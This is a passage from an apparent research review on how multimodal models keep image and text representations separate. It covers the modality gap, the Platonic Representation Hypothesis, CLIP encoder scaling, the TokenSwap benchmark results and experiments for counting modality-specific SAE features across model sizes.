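In the most direct experiment, Shanbhag and colleagues took eight meaningful words from each image's caption and replaced the visual token most similar to each word with that word's embedding. Other tokens then attended more to those positions. The researchers conclude that the model attends more to text tokens because those tokens still need processing.

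A simpler explanation is that PaliGemma-3B's text tokens attend more to text in general. On average, each text token received nearly twice as much attention from other text tokens as each visual token did. The replacement also changed the vector's length and direction along with its density, and the nearest word at the input may not mean the same thing as the patch it replaced. Inserting text that already carries context, such as a caption word's hidden state from a middle layer, would control for modality. If semantic density matters, that text should receive less attention than a bare word embedding.

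Models without a separate vision encoder, such as Gemma 4, provide another test, because their patches should carry little meaning when they enter the model. If density causes the separation, patches and text should be less separate in the early layers of these models than in PaliGemma's.

### Matching explanations to features

Captions rarely describe texture, fine shades or layout, and this missing information best explains why features for them survive training. It can't explain why the tokens for an ordinary picture of a dog lie far from the word "dog", because the caption mentions the dog. The modalities' separate starting points and a loss that isn't computed on visual tokens explain that distance better, since neither depends on what the picture shows.

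The need to identify a source could explain why hidden states carry information marking them as coming from an image or a caption. Semantic density may help explain why visual tokens at the input resemble text from deeper layers, but it doesn't explain why a feature would respond only to images. It might explain some of the separate neurons and experts in early layers, if tokens that already carry context need different processing from those that don't, but none of the experiments on density tested this.

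### What training can remove

Changing how a model is trained is the best way to find out which kinds of separation between modalities it needs. If the change removes a separation and the model works as well as before, that separation had persisted only because the original training didn't remove it.

The distance between modalities seems to be at least partly of this kind. Fuller captions reduced it in contrastive models. In generative models, VISTA removed the early mismatch, which helped Llama but not the Gemma models.

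The gap between image and text vectors can also be a disadvantage. Chowers and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, it makes contrastive models less robust. In *Fill the Gap*, Role, Meyer and Amblard (2025) searched a mixed collection of COCO images and captions with LLM2CLIP, a newer contrastive model that uses a language model to encode text. When the query was an image, the top result was an image 832 times as often as a caption. After they recomputed the vectors from image-text similarities alone, the ratio fell to between about 0.8 and 1.2. This method ignores similarities within a modality, so it was bound to reduce the bias, but it shows that the bias isn't built into the information the vectors contain. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* concludes that no single remedy suits every task and recommends first checking how a task uses the vectors.

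Training can also supply missing links between pictures and words, as it did for the zebras and for the slant of textured surfaces, but this doesn't show that the underlying features have merged. Reducing the cross-modal accuracy drop, as *TokenSwap* (2026) aims to do, wouldn't show this either, because a model could answer equally well from images and text while representing them differently.

A model can keep the information it needs about each modality without keeping a separate set of features for each. Suppose two photographs have the same caption, "a green lawn", but show different shades, and a user asks which is darker. The model can answer only if its hidden states for the two photographs differ in some way that the caption doesn't determine. They could differ along an image-only direction, or in how strongly they activate a "green" feature that text also activates. Similarly, a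 model that has to tell a picture from a caption needs some record of the source, but a marker indicating the modality could be enough.

Researchers would need to vary several conditions together to find out how much separation remains when it no longer helps a model perform its task. They could train generative models on the same images with brief or very detailed captions, and with or without a loss that pulls visual tokens towards text features. If texture features became shared between modalities only with detailed captions, while the distance between visual tokens and text features shrank mainly because of the extra loss, the two kinds of separation would have different causes. If texture features stayed separate under every condition and removing them still harmed answers about texture, a lack of detail in captions would not be enough to explain the separation.

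## Whether modality-specific features grow or shrink with scale

Larger multimodal models usually answer questions about images better, but better answers don't reveal whether a model keeps images and text more or less separate inside. Researchers have studied four quantities that bear on this:

- the number of modality-specific features, or their share of all features
- the modality gap between image and text representations
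- the similarity between separately trained vision and language models
- the cross-modal accuracy drop, which appears when pictures replace some of the words in a question

The number of modality-specific features, their share of all features, and the modality gap can move in different directions. Suppose a small model has 2,000 features, 1,000 of them specific to one modality, and a larger model has 6,000 features, 1,500 of them specific. The number of specific features has grown by half, but their share has fallen from 50 to 25 percent. The modality gap could shrink at the same time, because a single constant offset can produce most of it.

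"Scale" is ambiguous too. Some researchers measure it in parameters, some in training compute or data, and some use a model's benchmark scores instead.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks grow, those trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation of the world. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. Under the hypothesis, images and captions are like shadows of the same objects, and a strong enough model could infer those objects from either. The hypothesis matters for multimodal models built from separately trained parts, since Gideoni and colleagues found that LLaVA models had fewer typical visual failures when their two parts were more alike.

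The main evidence came from comparing nearest neighbours. Take n images with their captions. For each pair i, let Aᵢ be the k pairs whose images are most similar to image i according to a vision model, and let Bᵢ be the k pairs whose captions are most similar to caption i according to a language model. The score is

(1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

If the two lists of ten neighbours have two pairs in common on average, the score is 0.2. Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours from 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, so chance would give about 0.01. Stronger language models scored higher when compared with the vision model DINOv2. Computing the score doesn't involve comparing image vectors with text vectors, so it can change when the modality gap does not.

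### Agreement on broad categories

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that this test was too easy. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1 percent of the collection, so two models can agree on them by recognising only broad categories. In a larger collection, the image most similar to a photograph of a car might show another car in the same pose, while the caption most similar to the photograph's own might name the same model of car. The two models would then pick different neighbours, even though both choices are sensible.

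When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million pairs, the score for DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. Some decline is expected because a larger collection contains more near misses, but two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The score across modalities stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, at 1 percent of its size. The vision model and the language model therefore agree on which broad group an item belongs to, but hardly at all on which of thousands of similar items is closest.

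They also checked whether newer language models continue the 2024 trend. They tested 55 language models, fitted a line to the original ones and extended it to newer models stronger than the best of the originals. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the line predicted the newer models' similarity to DINOv2 less accurately than their average similarity would have (R² between −1.75 and −0.58, where 0 matches the average). On HellaSwag and Wikitext, which are closer to plain next-word prediction, the trend partly continued, with R² values of 0.30 and 0.49. Each comparison kept the vision model fixed, but the levelling off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2.

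Captions that omit details could explain the limit, so Koepke and colleagues had Gemini write descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. Agreement rose with description length but stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. When they compared how the models rank all the distances between photographs, agreement between language and vision models was only 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between two vision models. They used the detailed descriptions only to test the models, so this doesn't show what models would learn from training on them.

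The ImageNet results give less support to the claim that the disagreement lies in fine details. Within single classes, such as one breed of dog, agreement across modalities was 77 to 85 percent of the agreement between vision models. For class averages, it was 0.79, or 84 percent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. On this measure, agreement across modalities falls short by about as much for relations between classes as for photographs within a class.

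### Cleaner captions and the return of the trend

Later in 2026, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the trend depends on the captions. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3 on 1,024 pairs at a time and correlated each model's neighbour score with its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
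|---|---|
| CC3M, short and synthetic | 0.26 (not significant) |
| WIT, short and noisy, from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| DOCCI, long and written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, shortened to a tenth | 0.59 |

The shortened captions are the most useful comparison because they describe the same photographs, and length evidently matters little for the trend. Herbst and colleagues plausibly conclude that captions have to be clean and informative, but DOCCI's photographs also differ from those in the other two collections. Adding errors to the DOCCI captions while keeping the same photographs would be a better test. The correlation was also strong for a science test (0.73) but not significant for grade-school mathematics, so the trend holds for only some abilities.

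The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Koepke and colleagues asked whether a line fitted to older models predicts newer ones, while Herbst and colleagues computed one correlation over older and newer models together. That correlation can be high even if the newest models have stopped improving. Because Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, their result also concerns broad categories. It renews support for the claim that better language models agree more with vision models at that level, but it does not address the disagreement in large collections.

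Some of their other measurements indicate how much remains separate. On COCO and DOCCI, the best pairs of a vision model and a text model scored a little above 0.3. This was higher than the score for CLIP's two encoders, but models of the same modality scored about 0.5. On the Wikipedia pairs, about 100 dimensions were enough to reproduce most of the agreement, although the language models' hidden states have between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions. The other dimensions may contain modality-specific features, but they could also contain noise or shared information that counting neighbours doesn't detect.

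### Training objective and size

A small text model can align with vision models better than a very large text model does if its training objective favours what images and text have in common. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, trained text encoders as joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. Such an encoder learns to give two related inputs similar vectors, while a second term in the loss stops it from giving every input the same vector. One version learned from pairs of different texts about the same image, and another from pairs of damaged copies of a single text. A third model had the same architecture but learned to predict the next token.

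| Text model | Parameters | Neighbour score with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, different texts about one image | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| JEPA, damaged copies of one text | 109 million | 0.088 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |

The first three models had the same number of parameters and were trained on texts from the same collection, so the difference comes from what they learned to match or predict. A larger encoder did not help by itself. When trained on texts about 50 million images, the 33-million-parameter version scored 0.125 and the 109-million-parameter version scored 0.116.

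Balestriero and LeCun explain the result with a bound that applies directly to modality-specific features. Let f₁ and f₂ be encoders for two modalities, each with k uncorrelated outputs scaled to the same variance. Let ρ be the fraction of an encoder's output that depends on the scene and not on incidental details such as word choice or camera angle. Even after the best possible rotation Q,

E‖Q f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂)‖² ≥ 2k(1 − ρ)

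where ρ is the lower of the two encoders' values. Every dimension that an encoder uses for word choice is a dimension on which it can't match a photograph. In encoders that learned from Flickr30k captions, the scene accounted for 0.80 of the first JEPA's output and 0.61 of the next-token model's. With k = 32, the bound is about 13 for the JEPA and 25 for the next-token model. The measured errors were 33.5 and 40.3, so incidental details need not be the only source of disagreement.

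The training texts depend partly on vision, because they are matched only by the images they describe, and a captioning model with a CLIP encoder wrote most of them. Giving the next-token model pairs of captions for the same image hardly raised its score, so the advantage doesn't come from the pairing alone. The best score also depends on the settings, since a fourth training run with a different weight in the loss reached only 0.121. Still, the objective has a large effect at a fixed size, probably in part because it discards information, such as word choice, that a model needs to write text.

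Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared how models' hidden states affect their outputs. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Across 23 language models, the similarity in how these directions were arranged increased with model size up to about a billion parameters, then levelled off. DINOv2 and DINOv3 did not align with language models on this measure, and larger versions aligned even less. Vision models trained to name classes did align, although they had never processed text. This again suggests that alignment depends on what a model learns to output. However, the measure suits DINO poorly because DINO has no words or classes to output until a researcher adds them.

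They also tested whether the directions work across modalities. They rotated a language model's direction for "elephant" minus "dog" into the space of Qwen3-VL's vision encoder and added it to the patches of a dog photograph, just before the projector. The model then reported an elephant. Such edits succeeded 84 percent of the time in the 2-billion-parameter version and 77 percent in both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions. Three sizes are too few to establish a decline, but text directions showed no sign of transferring better to larger models.

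One small difference between modalities seems not to depend on model size. In *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) started from an item, moved to its nearest neighbours in one model and checked whether the neighbours of those items in another model led back to it. This worked slightly more often when the first step used a language model (0.577) than when it used a vision model (0.566). The difference had the same sign for nearly all models, from 5.7 million to 72 billion parameters. They interpret this as convergence towards language. But their synthetic tests show that tighter clustering in one model can produce the effect by itself, so it doesn't establish that vision models move towards language as they grow.

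### Larger encoders in CLIP

Studies of separately trained models can't measure the modality gap because the models share no embedding space. CLIP's image and text encoders do share one. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained CLIP with all 30 combinations of five vision encoders (10 to 352 million parameters) and six text encoders (3 to 145 million) in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*.

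On 5,000 COCO photographs, larger text encoders moved matching images and captions further apart, but by less when the vision encoder was also large. Larger vision encoders moved them further apart when the text encoder was small, but closer together when it was large.

Char and colleagues attribute the separation to overfitting by the text encoder. With an 86-million-parameter vision encoder, average performance on tasks without task-specific training was 38.2 percent with a 37-million-parameter text encoder and 37.0 percent with a 145-million-parameter one. They then doubled the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, for the text encoder only. With the encoders the same size as before, performance rose to 39.3 percent and matching images and captions moved closer together. Their larger training collection has about 12 million pairs, and the overfitting might disappear with the much larger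 collections that developers use for commercial models.

This result concerns the distance between matching pairs, which is not the same as the modality gap. For an image vector x and its caption vector y,

E‖x − y‖² = ‖μ_image − μ_text‖² + E‖(x − μ_image) − (y − μ_text)‖²

The first term on the right is the squared gap between the averages, and the second is the mismatch that remains after centring. If the left side rises from 1.0 to 1.2, the squared gap might have grown from 0.6 to 0.8 while the remaining mismatch stayed at 0.4, or it might have shrunk from 0.6 to 0.5 while the mismatch grew from 0.4 to 0.7. Char and colleagues say they measured the modality gap, but their explanation is based on the distance between matching pairs and on how evenly the vectors spread out. It therefore gives no reason to expect the gap to move in one direction as CLIP grows.

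In generative models, whether modality-specific features appear to grow or shrink with scale depends on the tool used to examine them. LatentLens found fitting words for only about a third of visual tokens in two models with more than 30 billion parameters, but the verbalization lens did much better on one of them.

### Replacing words with pictures

The most extensive evidence on scale concerns accuracy. *TokenSwap* replaces some of the words in MMLU's multiple-choice questions with generated pictures. In one question, pictures stand in for "cards", "aces" and "gas tank". The benchmark has 1,516 questions, with an average of 4.6 pictures each. It includes only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash got wrong when the replaced words were missing and right when captions of the pictures took their place. Two people shown a sample of the pictures chose the intended concept from four options 92 and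 89 percent of the time.

All 42 models did worse with pictures, including the strongest ones available in the spring of 2026. The drop ranged from 4.2 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B and averaged 19.6. Among open models without special training for reasoning, the drop was on average only 2.8 points smaller for each tenfold increase in training compute. Compute explained about a quarter of the variation in the drop (R² = 0.253). If that trend held, halving a 20-point drop would take nearly 4,000 times as much compute.

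The result changes when the drop is divided by a model's accuracy on the original text. A tenfold increase in compute was then associated with a 7.9-point reduction in this relative drop, and the fit was much better (R² = 0.811). The two measures differ clearly within model families. Each cell in the table gives the model's size, the drop in points and, in brackets, the relative drop in percent.

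| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 1B: 26.8 (59) | 8B: 47.4 (62) | 40B: 35.2 (41) |
| InternVL2.5 | 1B: 20.2 (44) | 8B: 37.4 (49) | 78B: 32.0 (35) |
| InternVL3 | 1B: 21.8 (43) | 8B: 27.6 (35) | 78B: 25.8 (27) |
| Qwen2-VL | 2B: 20.9 (38) | 7B: 22.3 (32) | 72B: 17.4 (19) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B: 21.1 (31) | 7B: 14.8 (22) | 72B: 17.8 (20) |
| Qwen3-VL | 4B: 18.4 (26) | 8B: 21.1 (27) | 32B: 19.9 (22) |
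| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5B: 16.2 (40) | 7B: 40.9 (58) | 72B: 45.8 (50) |

When pictures replace words, the drop in accuracy, measured in percentage points, doesn't shrink steadily with model size in any of the seven families. But the smallest models score too low with words to drop far. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B scored 40.9 percent with words and 24.7 percent with pictures, which is what guessing would give, so its drop could hardly have been larger. In the other six families, the largest model had the smallest drop relative to its accuracy with words. Larger models therefore seem to keep more of their ability with pictures, though the improvement is slow.

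Training makes a bigger difference than size. Reasoning models dropped by an average of 10.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the others. Many of the reasoning models are also newer and stronger overall, so pairs of the same size are a better comparison. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-4B dropped by 10.9 points, compared with 18.4 for the ordinary version. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the drops were 12.0 and 21.1. Asking ordinary models to think step by step had no consistent effect.

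Training on swapped data also reduced the drop. *TokenSwap* reports training Qwen2-VL-7B on about 117,000 extra examples, either as plain text or with pictures in place of some words. The drop was 26.8 points after training on plain text and 16.7 after training with pictures, while accuracy on text stayed about the same. In InternVL3-8B, a smaller amount of swapped data reduced the drop from 30.3 to 23.0 points, mainly by raising accuracy with pictures. These reductions are several times what the compute trend would predict from a tenfold increase in compute.

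### Why accuracy says little about features

Two control experiments narrow down the possible causes of the drop in accuracy. In the first, nine models received the original text and blank white images the same size as the pictures. Their accuracy changed by at most one point, so the length of the input does not explain the drop. In the second, each picture showed the printed word instead of the object. Seven of the nine models lost only 0.4 to 7.0 points, and most of their drop came when natural pictures replaced the printed words.

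The same overall drop can hide different problems in small and large models:

| Model | Words | Printed words in images | Pictures of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 50.2 | 29.7 | 28.4 |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3 | 87.3 | 68.5 |

The two models have similar drops of 21.8 and 25.8 points. But the small model loses nearly all of its accuracy when words are shown as images, while the large one stays fairly accurate on printed words and loses the most on pictures of objects. A plot of the drop against model size would show little change, even though the two models fail in very different ways.

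Recognition errors also accumulate when a question contains several pictures. Suppose an answer depends on five pictures, and a model recognises each one independently with a probability of 95 percent. It recognises all five only 77 percent of the time. If the probability rises to 98 percent, it recognises all five 90 percent of the time. The drop would shrink by more than half even if the model represented images and text as separately as before. Accuracy also depends on the kind of picture. On questions that had both kinds, it was 4.6 points higher with generated pictures than with pictures from the web, which often contain distracting details.

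A small drop doesn't show that a model shares features between modalities either, because a model could handle pictures and words equally well using the largely separate components that Nikankin and colleagues found for them. Training on swapped data seems to teach skills tied to a particular kind of image. When Qwen2-VL-7B trained on images of printed words, its accuracy at reading such words rose from 90.0 to 92.7 percent, but its accuracy on questions with natural pictures fell from 44.7 to 43.9 percent. If the training had merged image and text features more generally, both should have improved.

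### Counting features across model sizes

The SAE studies discussed above don't show whether the number of modality-specific features grows or shrinks with scale, because they compare different encoders, layers and SAE settings. A direct answer would require counting these features in several sizes of one model family, using matched SAEs. The closest result comes from Lee and colleagues, who found that larger versions of four encoders still had different directions for matching image and text concepts. This suggests that scale doesn't simply merge these image and text directions, but it doesn't show how the number of separate features changes.

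The size of the SAE could by itself produce a trend in the number of modality-specific features. Suppose a model has 3,000 concepts, each with slightly different directions for images and text, for a total of 6,000 directions. An SAE with 6,000 features can give every direction its own feature, and all of them will look specific to one modality. An SAE with only 4,000 features has to merge some directions. If it merges only the image and text versions of the same concept, it ends up with 2,000 shared features and 2,000 single-modality ones. The larger SAE would then show three times as many single-modality features as the smaller one, even though the model is the same.

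This problem would arise in an ordinary comparison, because researchers often make an SAE's dictionary a fixed multiple of the length of the hidden state. With a multiple of eight, a model with 2,048 numbers per hidden state gets 16,384 features, and one with 4,096 gets 32,768. Using the same dictionary size for both models could also bias the comparison. If the larger model represents more concepts, its SAE has to merge more of them into single features, which could make the model's representations look more shared across modalities than they are.

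Researchers could instead train SAEs of several sizes on each model and compare how the results change with SAE size. The models should share a vision encoder and training data and differ only in the size of the language backbone, since changing the encoder could alter the image features. Each SAE should be trained on the same mix of images and texts and at the same relative depth, with several random seeds. It would help to report the number of modality-specific features, their share of all features, and their share of total activation, both at equal dictionary size and at equal reconstruction error. The modality scores should be computed both from raw activations and from only those that pass the SAE's threshold.

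A larger model has room for more features of every kind, so a higher count of image-only features would be unsurprising. A change in their share of all features that held at every dictionary size would be more informative. Researchers would also need to ablate the additional features, such as those for fine shades or textures, and check whether the larger model loses the corresponding ability. If it didn't, scale would have added features that the model doesn't depend on.
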